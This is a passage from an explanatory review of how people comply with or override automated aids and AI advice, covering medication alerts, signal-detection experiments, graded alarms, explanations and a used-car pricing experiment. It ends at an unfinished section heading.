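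Still, nothing in the trial suggests that the judges should have complied much more than they did. If anything, their reliance level of about 20% was slightly higher than the level under the estimated policy, though the extra compliance did no detectable harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In Dane County, the advice was no better than the judges' own decisions, so a modest effect there doesn't show that judges stubbornly rejected good advice.

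### Doctors and medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reported that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of the 7,098 interaction alerts they received in 2020.

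Such rates may be close to optimal if most alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) examined the medical records behind 382 alerts and found that only 28 of them, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who recognised every relevant alert in this sample would have overridden the other 93%. A doctor who couldn't tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones should still have overridden all of them, unless missing a relevant alert was more than about 13 times as bad as acting on an irrelevant one. However, the researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general are probably relevant more often than this.

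Doctors also sometimes override an alert but still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did what they said, about 60% of the overrides followed the software's advice, and doctors disregarded only about 37% of all alerts.

To judge whether an override was justified, researchers usually have pharmacists or doctors compare the stated reason with the patient's records and clinical guidelines. The judgment therefore doesn't depend on what later happened to the patient. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these experts found between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Experts within a study agreed closely, but for drug interactions the share they judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another, according to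 the review. Both the alerts and the standards probably differed between hospitals.

One of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that an override rate is not very informative by itself. It covered several kinds of alert shown to doctors treating outpatients between 2009 and 2011. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that the overrides the experts reviewed were typical.

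| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug the patient may be allergic to | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| A drug that duplicates another | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| An interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48 |
| The patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were justified and nearly all the kidney overrides were not. A hospital that aimed for a lower override rate on every type of alert would push doctors to follow many allergy alerts that they were right to dismiss. The kidney overrides are good evidence of under-compliance, at least by the experts' standards.

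Doctors still override some alerts inappropriately when many of the irrelevant ones have been removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined interaction alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many of the unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Experts judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most. The remaining 158 overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as damage to the heart or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Poly and colleagues' review included five studies that examined actual harm, and in all five, inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug events.

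Most of this research cannot detect when doctors needlessly change a prescription in response to an irrelevant alert, because the experts review only the alerts that doctors overrode. The sample of 382 alerts is an exception, since it included 182 that doctors had not overridden. Only 28 alerts in the whole sample were relevant, so at least 154 of those 182 (85%) were irrelevant. If doctors changed the prescription each time, they may have been complying too often with the same kinds of alert that they were overriding in large numbers.

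## Why do people depart from the optimum, and is the benchmark fair to them?

People tend to give good aids too little weight, and in several experiments they gave poor aids too much. Most of the explanations psychologists have offered account for only one of these errors. A more basic doubt is whether the benchmark is fair, because the calculation of the optimal policy leaves out things that matter to users, such as the effort of checking a case. If the calculation leaves out too much, people may be behaving sensibly when they depart from the policy.

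### Not knowing who is better

Users can't weigh advice properly if they misjudge how often the aid is right. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites several experiments in which people underestimated how often imperfect aids were right. In one, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people in a simulated warehouse an aid that was right 75% of the time, but told some of them to expect 60%, some 75% and some 90%. Those told 60% ended up underestimating the aid, as did those told the correct figure, while those told 90% came closer to the true figure.

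Better information doesn't always help. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, people used an automated aid to look for mines in images. Telling some of them how many false alarms to expect did not significantly improve their detection.

Users also need to know their own accuracy. The people who sorted blue samples from orange ones knew their aid was right 93% of the time, but had to work out their own accuracy from the feedback. After 50 practice images, someone who is right 84% of the time could estimate this to within about five percentage points. That would usually be enough to notice that the aid was better, but few people keep count of their correct answers.

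In experiments described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students saw 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, some of them were told how many errors they and the detector had made, so they did not have to keep count themselves. The students then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Among students who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% still chose their own decisions.

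These students must have known about the difference, though the choice cost them little. If a student was wrong in 20% of trials and the detector in 10%, the student would lose 50 cents on average by choosing themselves over the detector. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of these experiments explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

### Overconfidence, or reluctance to move the cutoff?

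An overconfident user overrides the aid on evidence that is too weak. The average cutoffs in the colour task correspond to overriding the aid at 75% certainty instead of the optimal 93%. Someone might use such a cutoff because they mistake 75% certainty for 93% and believe they are following the optimal rule, or because they judge their certainty correctly but are reluctant to move the cutoff. The cutoffs alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

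Reluctance has some independent support, because people also adjust their cutoffs too little when they work without an aid. Overconfidence has some support too, because people overestimate their performance more in difficult tasks, where researchers have also found a larger shortfall.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested overconfidence more directly. They had 80 students in Tel Aviv sort products by the length of a bar, first alone and then with an aid. The students' own d′ was about 1.8. Half of them got a better aid, with a d′ of 2.6, and half got a worse one, with a d′ of 1.05. Everyone practised with feedback, but only half of each group still received it in the 200 aided trials. Each point a student earned was a ticket in a cash lottery.

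The table compares how far the students moved their cutoffs with how far they should have moved them. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the earlier formulas, assuming that the user's errors and the aid's errors were independent.

| | Strong aid, feedback | Strong aid, no feedback | Weak aid, feedback | Weak aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift after an alarm | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
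| Average shift after silence | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Best shift in each direction | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d′ that the average shifts should give | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| d′ that students reached | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the strong aid moved their cutoffs a little more than half as far as they should have, much like the colour sorters. With feedback, the average shift was almost exactly right. People can therefore overcome whatever reluctance they have. The colour sorters also had feedback, but only 150 aided trials including practice, while these students had 280 and a small incentive.

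All four groups also did worse than their average cutoffs would predict. The averages may hide large differences between people, or the students may have looked less carefully once they had an aid. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students gave the weak aid too much weight and should have ignored it, since they did worse with it than alone. But the average shifts were about right or too small, so too much weight can't be the whole explanation, and an optimal user would have gained slightly from this aid.

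The students' ratings offer only limited support for overconfidence as an explanation. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 and their trust in the strong aid at 3.4, although the aid was much better than they were. But students who were more confident did not use the aid less. Students who trusted the aid more moved their cutoffs further after silence, with a correlation of 0.31. This correlation seems to pool users of both aids, so it may only show that students trust and use a better aid more. Feedback improved students' use of the strong aid but did not measurably change their trust in it.

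Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that people treat the aid as a teammate, feeling that they should use some of its advice, because it was provided to help them, and also contribute something themselves. In an experiment on human advice that they cite, experts accepted about 20% of the advice they got from novices, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of anyone's advice. A habit of giving every adviser a middling weight would explain why people underuse good aids and overuse bad ones. This is still a guess, which Wiczorek and Meyer made after seeing their results, and they didn't ask their own participants about teamwork.

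### Do people neglect base rates?

When signals are rare, most of an aid's alarms can be false even if it detects most of the signals. Many people, including doctors, overlook this and mistake the hit rate for the predictive value, an error psychologists call base rate neglect.

Someone who makes this mistake will take alarms too seriously when signals are rare. Base rate neglect can help explain over-compliance with alarms, but not why people dismiss true ones. It can't explain the shortfall in the colour task, since the two colours were equally common. The airport screeners complied with about the same share of alarms as were right, so they seem to have learned the predictive value from experience without calculating it.

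von Felten and colleagues examined what happens when an AI shares this fault. Their participants read that colds were extremely common, influenza common and dengue fever very rare in Europe. They then diagnosed 60 patients with each of two AIs, answering both before and after seeing its advice. One AI had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other had learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that each AI was right about exactly half of them.

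Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they didn't ignore dengue's rarity, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced AI reduced the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced AI raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, participants with the unbalanced AI also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice.

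The researchers interpret the drift as human and machine bias reinforcing each other. A more charitable reading is that the drift was reasonable, because an AI that keeps diagnosing dengue is some evidence that dengue is common among these patients. Dengue was in fact far from rare among them, because the researchers had drawn the cases from data with equal numbers of each disease. A participant who kept using the base rates in the instructions would have reasoned correctly from the information given, but would probably have made more mistakes.

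### Losing trust after an error

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students at first considered an automated aid trustworthy, but distrusted even a reliable one after seeing it make mistakes. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, whether or not the aid deserved it. Dietvorst and colleagues made a similar argument about forecasting algorithms in 2015, and researchers now often call the tendency algorithm aversion. One proposed cause is that people expect machines to be perfect and so judge them harshly for a single error.

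An error should count heavily, though, if the user doesn't know how good the aid is. Suppose a user thinks the aid's accuracy is equally likely to be 93% or 60%. An error is 5.7 times as likely from the worse aid (0.40 ÷ 0.07), while a correct answer is only 1.55 times as likely from the better one (0.93 ÷ 0.60), so it takes about four correct answers to offset one error. Trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly therefore isn't in itself a sign of bias. The colour sorters had less reason to react this way, because they already knew the aid would be wrong 7% of the time.

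Trust does not always collapse. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students trusted the strong aid as much after the 200 trials as before them, but they had already seen it make errors in training, and any loss of trust may have happened then. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant in which one subsystem failed from time to time. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) report that these participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control, even after a failure.

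The study of unbalanced AI errors is weak evidence for algorithm aversion. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the unbalanced AI's correct answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. von Felten and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the systematic errors and stopped listening. But the same people gave up correct answers for the unbalanced AI's wrong advice 25% of the time, about twice as often as they accepted its correct advice. People who had stopped listening would not have switched in either case. Anyone who had just read that dengue was very rare also had a good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, even if they had no dislike of algorithms.

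### What the benchmark leaves out

The policy is optimal for a user who knows how accurate both they and the aid are, whose errors are independent of the aid's, and for whom examining a case takes no time or effort. Meyer and Kuchar state several of these assumptions. They also assume that an alarm doesn't change how well the user sees the case, although they cite an experiment suggesting that people may look more carefully after one. They leave out workload, but note that even a rather insensitive aid may be worth having if its advice takes less effort to obtain than other information.

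Moray and Inagaki made the classic objection of this kind in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Earlier researchers had called operators complacent for missing an automated system's malfunctions. Moray and Inagaki replied that a missed malfunction doesn't by itself prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. Researchers have to work out how often the operator should check the system, and only an operator who checks less often than that is complacent.

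The aid used earlier to illustrate base rates, for example, catches 90% of signals, and signals occur in 1% of cases, so in 10,000 cases it is silent 9,415 times and wrong in ten of those. Suppose a check takes one minute away from other work and always reveals whether there is a signal. Checking all the silent cases would then take almost 16 hours for every signal found. Unless missing a signal is worse than losing that much other work, the operator shouldn't check silent cases at all, and will miss a tenth of all signals without being complacent.

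The same test applies to the screeners who missed most of the bombs their software failed to flag. By Bayes' rule, only about 1.2% of the unflagged images in that experiment contained a bomb. The screeners relied on the software too much only if they searched unflagged images less carefully than a 1.2% chance of a bomb justified, and a high miss rate doesn't show that they did.

### When deferring saves effort

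Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put effort into the calculation. In their model, a user sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving the problem also costs effort, worth λ, whether or not the answer is right. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the user with probability P(user), the expected payoffs are

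accepting: P(AI) × γ − [1 − P(AI)] × β

solving: P(user) × γ − [1 − P(user)] × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

P(AI) ≥ P(user) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence and a wrong one costs nothing. A user who is right 85% of the time earns 5.1 pence on average by solving the problem, and 4.8 pence by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the effort of solving the problem is worth more than 0.3 pence to the user, they should accept the AI's answer even though they are more accurate. If the effort is worth one penny, they should accept the answer of any AI that is right more than 68% of the time. If a correct answer earned 60 pence, that threshold would rise to 83%.

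Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for correct answers that the user works out alone. A bonus of λ ÷ P(user), about 1.2 pence in this example, exactly offsets the effort.

The model doesn't cover a user who gets a useful impression of the case just by looking, or who combines that impression with the advice. It applies best when reaching an independent answer takes real work, as in reviewing a contract.

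In the accompanying experiment, 180 people recruited online had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. The first group of 60 earned 6 pence per correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen the category themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen the category themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The last row of the table is calculated from the averages above it.

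| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it where people usually do better than the AI | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accepted it where the AI usually does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
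| Correct answers in five minutes | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

The bonuses clearly made people accept fewer answers, but their effect on accuracy is doubtful. The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant, but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, it would have to be about four times as large to be significant. Even the improvement from 50% to 57%, which is 0.25 standard deviations, would not be significant in such a comparison.

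The experiment also tests only part of the theory, because it varied the rewards and not the effort. It shows that people respond to payment, but not that effort had made them defer. Even the group without a bonus accepted the AI's answer in only 22% of the cases where people usually do better. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment that varied effort by changing the contrast of the items people inspected. People didn't give the aid more weight when inspection was harder.

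### Doing worse than the aid alone

These objections could make apparent over-compliance reasonable. Effort is a reason to defer more to the aid, and so are overlapping errors, at least when the aid is much the better judge. But neither excuses overriding a good aid too often, which was the common fault in the detection experiments.

The colour task is the clearest test because its participants did worse than if they had simply copied the aid, and that comparison needs no calculated optimum. Copying would have taken less effort than judging the images, required no knowledge of statistics, and worked however the errors were related. The shortfall in d′ was 0.37, 0.25 and 0.24 in the three experiments, although the last difference just missed Bartlett and McCarley's threshold for a credible effect. Similarly, the students who chose their own decisions over the soldier detector's could see the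 error counts, and choosing the detector would have taken no effort.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants in the colour task ignored the aid's strength ratings to avoid the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial. That might have been sensible, but it doesn't explain the larger puzzle of why they overrode the aid's plain verdict so often.

### Optimal for whom?

A policy can be optimal for the user without being optimal for the organisation. In Holstein and colleagues' model, an organisation that cares only about accuracy wants the user to solve the problem whenever the user is more likely than the aid to be right. The user has to put in the effort, so the user's best policy is to defer to it somewhat sooner. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but telling the user to be more careful wouldn't change which policy is best for the user.

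Paying people to answer independently can create a new conflict. In the group with a bonus on every photograph, someone who agreed with the AI could earn twice as much by choosing the same category by hand as by accepting its answer. Participants in this group repeated the AI's advice by hand 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus, and some said they did it for the money.

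The organisation may also care about more than accuracy. The group with the targeted bonus was slightly more accurate than the group without a bonus, but it was slower and produced about one fewer correct answer in five minutes. An employer with a long queue of cases might prefer the faster group.

The colour sorters had conflicting interests of another kind. They received ten dollars however well they sorted, and were instructed to use their own best judgment. They lost nothing by making up their own minds if they preferred that to copying a machine. But a mining company that employed them would have had about ten wrongly sorted samples in every hundred instead of seven.

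## Can a better display bring compliance closer to the optimum?

An employer whose staff override a good aid too often could start by changing how the aid presents its advice. A new display can reduce discrimination loss by helping users tell correct advice from wrong advice. It can instead make them follow the aid more or less often whether or not the advice is correct, which affects only reliance loss. Researchers can distinguish these effects by measuring separately how often users follow correct and wrong advice. If users follow more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice, the display has helped them discriminate, but if they follow more of both, it has mainly persuaded them to comply more often.

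### Alarms with several levels

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed alarms that indicate how likely a danger is, which keeps some of the information a yes-or-no alarm discards. For example, a yellow light could mean a possible fault and a red light a probable one. Researchers call these graded or likelihood alarms.

In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested likelihood and binary alarms on 44 students (*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*). The simulated chemical plant was much the same as in Manzey and colleagues' earlier experiment, and the students again had arithmetic to do and no way to inspect the containers. All three versions of the alarm had a d′ of 1.7 and flagged 68 of 100 containers, but they used one, two or three colours to flag them. After a practice block, the students learned how often each colour was right. They lost two points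 whether they responded to a false alarm or ignored a correct one, so the best policy was to respond to any colour that was right more than half the time.

| Alarm | Colour | Times shown | Share that were right | Times students responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three colours | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
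| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The three groups responded to 38, 28 and 29 of the 68 alerts, which was not a significant difference. But the number of wrong decisions fell significantly with each added colour. Based on the figures in the table, the expected number of wrong decisions on flagged containers is about 35 with one colour, 22 with two and 18 with three. The students improved because they were better at choosing which alerts to answer, so graded alarms did bring compliance closer to the optimum in this experiment.

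The third colour could not have helped an optimal user. Someone who answers only the red alerts makes about 17 mistakes with two colours, and no policy does better with three, because the amber alerts were right exactly half the time. The third colour probably helped the students because it made the worst alerts easier to ignore. With two colours, they answered 23% of the yellow alerts, when they should have answered none. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students may have treated yellow like green, in which case an ordinary alarm with a higher cutoff might have worked as well.

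The benefit also depends on the payoffs. The colours reduced unnecessary repairs but made no significant difference to missed faults. If a missed fault were 20 times as bad as an unnecessary repair, the students should have responded to every alert, including the yellow ones, which were right 18% of the time. The colours would then not have helped an optimal user, and would have harmed anyone who ignored an alert because it was yellow.

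Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found a similar improvement. People with likelihood alarms responded less often overall and less often to false alarms, but more often to true ones, especially when their workload was high.

Graded alarms do not always help. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, describes one study in which they helped only if they were prone to false alarms rather than misses, and another that found no benefit. In her own experiment, 115 students looked for an abnormal cell among five irregular shapes. Some had an ordinary aid that was right 84% of the time. Others had one of three equally sensitive graded aids, which gave no verdict when their evidence was weak. The most cautious gave a verdict on 47% of the samples and was right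 on 96% of those. Students did better with an aid than without one, but the graded aids were not significantly better than the ordinary one.

One likely reason is that Swanson's students could see the cells, which left less for a graded aid to add. By the earlier formulas, a user who is right 75% of the time alone, and whose errors are independent of the aid's, could reach 86% by making perfect use of the ordinary aid and 89% by making perfect use of all the evidence behind its verdicts. An experiment with 23 people in each group could easily miss a gain of two or three points. Wiczorek and colleagues' students had no information except the colours, so the colours could make a much bigger difference.

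### Five ways of expressing the same evidence

The people who sorted blue samples from orange ones made no detectable use of the aid's strength ratings, perhaps because they didn't know how to interpret them. For the user in the worked example, the best cutoff for following the aid was a rating of 0.56. This is equivalent to odds of about 5 to 1, or 84% certainty when the two colours are equally common. Working alone, this user is also right 84% of the time. If the aid showed its certainty as a percentage, users could therefore be given a simple rule, which is to follow the aid when that percentage is higher than their own accuracy.

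Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether a clearer format would help. In three experiments, people did the colour task with a 93% reliable aid that always gave its verdict and indicated how strong its evidence was. In the first two experiments, the aid showed this strength as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it used words, either alone or with a spatial display.

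Performance was similar in every format and no better than some of the least efficient models predicted. A small benefit may have gone undetected, but a large one was possible, since people's d′ in the earlier colour experiments had been about 1.0 below the best possible. Bartlett and McCarley conclude that changing the format is unlikely to improve performance dramatically.

So people used graded advice well when they had no evidence of their own and hardly at all when they did. The experiments differ in other ways, including the second task in the chemical plant, but the comparison suggests that people can understand a statement of likelihood and struggle to weigh it against what they see.

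### Accuracy and confidence figures

An overall accuracy figure can help users judge how strong their own evidence must be before they override the aid, although they can't use it to identify which advice is wrong. The benefit is uncertain, since the colour sorters knew their aid's accuracy and still moved their cutoffs too little.

In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and they did best when the display stated the AI's accuracy. This may have been only because they accepted more of its answers. Guo and colleagues report that, among people who saw the AI's answer, those who saw nothing else did worst. People did better if the display also highlighted random words in the review, and better still if it gave similar examples or highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The displays ranked in the same order by how often people accepted the AI's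 answers. Random highlights can't have helped anyone recognise a wrong answer, because they contain no information about whether a review is genuine. But the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that made them accept more of its answers would have improved their results.

Confidence figures differ from case to case, so they could help users discriminate if the AI is right more often when its confidence is high. In Holstein and colleagues' photograph experiment, people without a bonus discriminated well, accepting the AI's answer much more often where it usually does better than people. But every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the figures contributed.

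*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites four studies from 2023 to 2025 in which information about reliability did help people tell correct advice from wrong. Marusich and colleagues showed users how uncertain the AI was in each case, Kim and colleagues had a language model express its own uncertainty, and Spitzer and colleagues told users where the AI tends to be accurate. Ma and colleagues estimated both the AI's and the user's chances of being right. This addresses a problem with showing only the AI's confidence, since someone who knows that the AI is 80% certain still has to judge whether they can do better themselves.

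These results conflict with the colour experiments, where confidence ratings didn't help. This may be because every colour sample was equally difficult, so people couldn't tell from a sample whether the aid was more likely to get it wrong. In more varied tasks, a low confidence rating may draw attention to a difficulty that the user can also see.

### Making users decide first

Some designers ask users to record their own answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such measures reduced overreliance but required more effort. Reducing overreliance may not bring compliance closer to the optimum if users also reject more of the correct advice.

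The best available evidence is Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the experiment on predicting rearrests. They found that deciding first lowered reliance loss but slightly raised discrimination loss. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but they judged the people who decided first more favourably because that group's rational baseline was slightly lower.

Whether the AI helped also depended on the form of the answer. Participants with the AI did better than people alone when they gave a probability of rearrest, but only about as well when they had to answer yes or no. Giving a probability lets a user move part of the way towards the AI's prediction, instead of having to choose between switching completely and keeping their original answer.

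Deciding first seems most likely to help people who would otherwise copy an answer they could have checked, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants did with the puzzles. It may do harm when people already cling to their own answers, as Schemmer and colleagues' participants mostly did after deciding first.

### Explanations

In theory, explaining the AI's advice can't help the rational decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework spot mistakes, because an explanation derived from the case and the advice contains no further evidence. Explanations can therefore help only people who have overlooked something or can't work out what it implies.

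Explanations often don't help. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they studied the model instead of the case.

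Guo and colleagues suggest explaining when the AI tends to be right rather than how it reaches its answers. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help most when they let users check the AI's answer. For instance, a drawn route through a maze is easy to check, but a list of the words that influenced a verdict on a hotel review leaves the reader about as unsure as before.

### The used-car experiment

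The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* can test this directly because it recorded responses to correct and wrong advice under four displays. Its 240 participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. They judged whether the asking prices of cars on a German website were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand. Each participant saw the photographs, the specifications and the AI's advice for 16 cars. The advice came from the language model GPT-5.1 and was right for 12 of the 16. Participants received a fixed payment and no feedback.

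The plainest display showed only the AI's overall verdict. A second also showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, and a third showed the overall verdict with a short explanation. The richest showed all three verdicts, each with an explanation. Sixty people used each display. Some of the middle figures below are calculated from the reported shares of all decisions.

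| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

With the richest display, people followed 9.6 percentage points more of the correct advice than with the plainest, and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. The two increases would have been equal if the richer display had made people agree with the AI more often regardless of whether it was right. The second was 0.88 times the first, which is close to that pattern. A display that helped people recognise mistakes would have made them follow less of the wrong advice.

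Accuracy improved anyway because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. In 100 decisions, 75 come with correct advice and 25 with wrong advice:

- Extra correct advice followed: 0.096 × 75 = 7.2
- Extra wrong advice followed: 0.084 × 25 = 2.1

The net gain is 5.1 correct decisions per 100. A uniform 9.6-point rise in agreement would have produced a gain of 4.8, so greater agreement can explain nearly all of the improvement.

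Accuracy differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between the plainest and richest displays. Overrides of wrong advice fell across the four displays, but not significantly, and each person saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment measured that fall imprecisely. When the researchers pooled the groups, the separate verdicts significantly reduced these overrides, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations changed them little, from 40.0% to 37.7%, while raising the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The effect of explanations on agreement did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, so these results don't show that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

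Accuracy can rise while discrimination gets worse. When the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict, people who saw both verdicts followed 80.0% of the correct advice and 75.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 70.8% and 62.5% among those who did not see them. The share of advice followed therefore rose more for wrong advice than for correct advice, but people who saw the verdicts still made 3.8 more correct decisions per 100 because the AI was usually right.

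The experiment may understate how well explanations work in general. The researchers had the model argue for each verdict using only the photographs or only the specifications, and they barred any wording in the overall explanation that might reveal a conflict between the two. Participants read a case for the AI's verdict and nothing against it. Less one-sided explanations might do better. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that inconsistencies within a language model's explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

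### When persuasion is enough

The used-car participants would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI, eight percentage points more than they achieved with the richest display. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a display that only persuades people like this to follow the AI more often is still useful.

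Whether it would help other users depends on how accurate they are. Suppose that users start from their own answer, and a display gets them to switch to the AI's answer in a random share s of the disagreements. Their accuracy becomes

(1 − s) × accuracy of the user alone + s × accuracy of the AI

If the AI is right 75% of the time and users switch to its answer in a fifth of the disagreements, users who are right 60% of the time alone improve to 63%. With the same AI and display, users who are right 90% of the time alone drop to 87%. These results hold however the errors of the user and the AI are related.

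An AI's weak spots create the same problem for a single user. Suppose people respond to the richest display exactly as they did in the experiment, but with the AI from the earlier example, which is right in 90% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. The display increases correct decisions by about eight per 100 familiar cases but reduces them by three per 100 unfamiliar ones. A designer who looked only at the average would see an improvement as long as unfamiliar cases were fairly rare.

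Before choosing a persuasive display, a designer needs to know how well users do without the aid, preferably for each kind of case. The used-car experiment had no group that worked without the AI. It also excluded professional car dealers, who may well judge prices better than an AI that is right three times in four. If so, the display that worked best in the experiment could be the worst of the four for dealers.

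## When should a designer change who decides, or what advice is given?

A new display leaves every decision to the user. A designer can also remove the user or the aid, or divide the cases between them. If the user must make the final decision, the designer can still change when the aid gives advice and what it recommends, to suit how people actually respond.

### Forecasting how user and aid will do together

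McCarley compared aided performance with models of joint decision-making, partly to help designers weigh the benefits and drawbacks of detection aids. The designer first measures how accurate the users and the aid are separately, on the same kind of case, and then predicts how well they will perform together. Assuming that users will follow the optimal policy gives a poor prediction, because people seldom do.

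The table gives two more realistic forecasts for a user with a d′ of 2. One uses cutoffs at ±0.54, like those of the average colour sorter. The other uses the coin flip, which came closest to people's performance in the baggage experiments. All the figures assume that errors are independent and that signals and noise are equally common.

| Correct decisions | Aid with d′ of 1 | Aid with d′ of 2 | Aid with d′ of 3 |
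|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Aid alone | 69.1% | 84.1% | 93.3% |
| Together, optimal policy | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| Together, cutoffs at ±0.54 | 85.8% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| Together, coin flip | 76.6% | 84.1% | 88.7% |

Under both realistic forecasts, the strongest aid does better deciding alone than with a user, although a forecast based on the optimal policy would lead the designer to keep the user. For each of the other two aids, only one of the realistic forecasts shows a gain from pairing the aid with a user, so the designer needs a trial with real users.

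If the cutoffs are at ±0.54, the user and the aid together do better than either alone when the aid's accuracy is between about 63% and 92%. For a user with a d′ of 1, the range is only 57% to 76%. The aid should therefore take over at a lower accuracy when the task is hard. This fits the pattern of shortfalls in *Leaving money on the table*.

### What 106 experiments found

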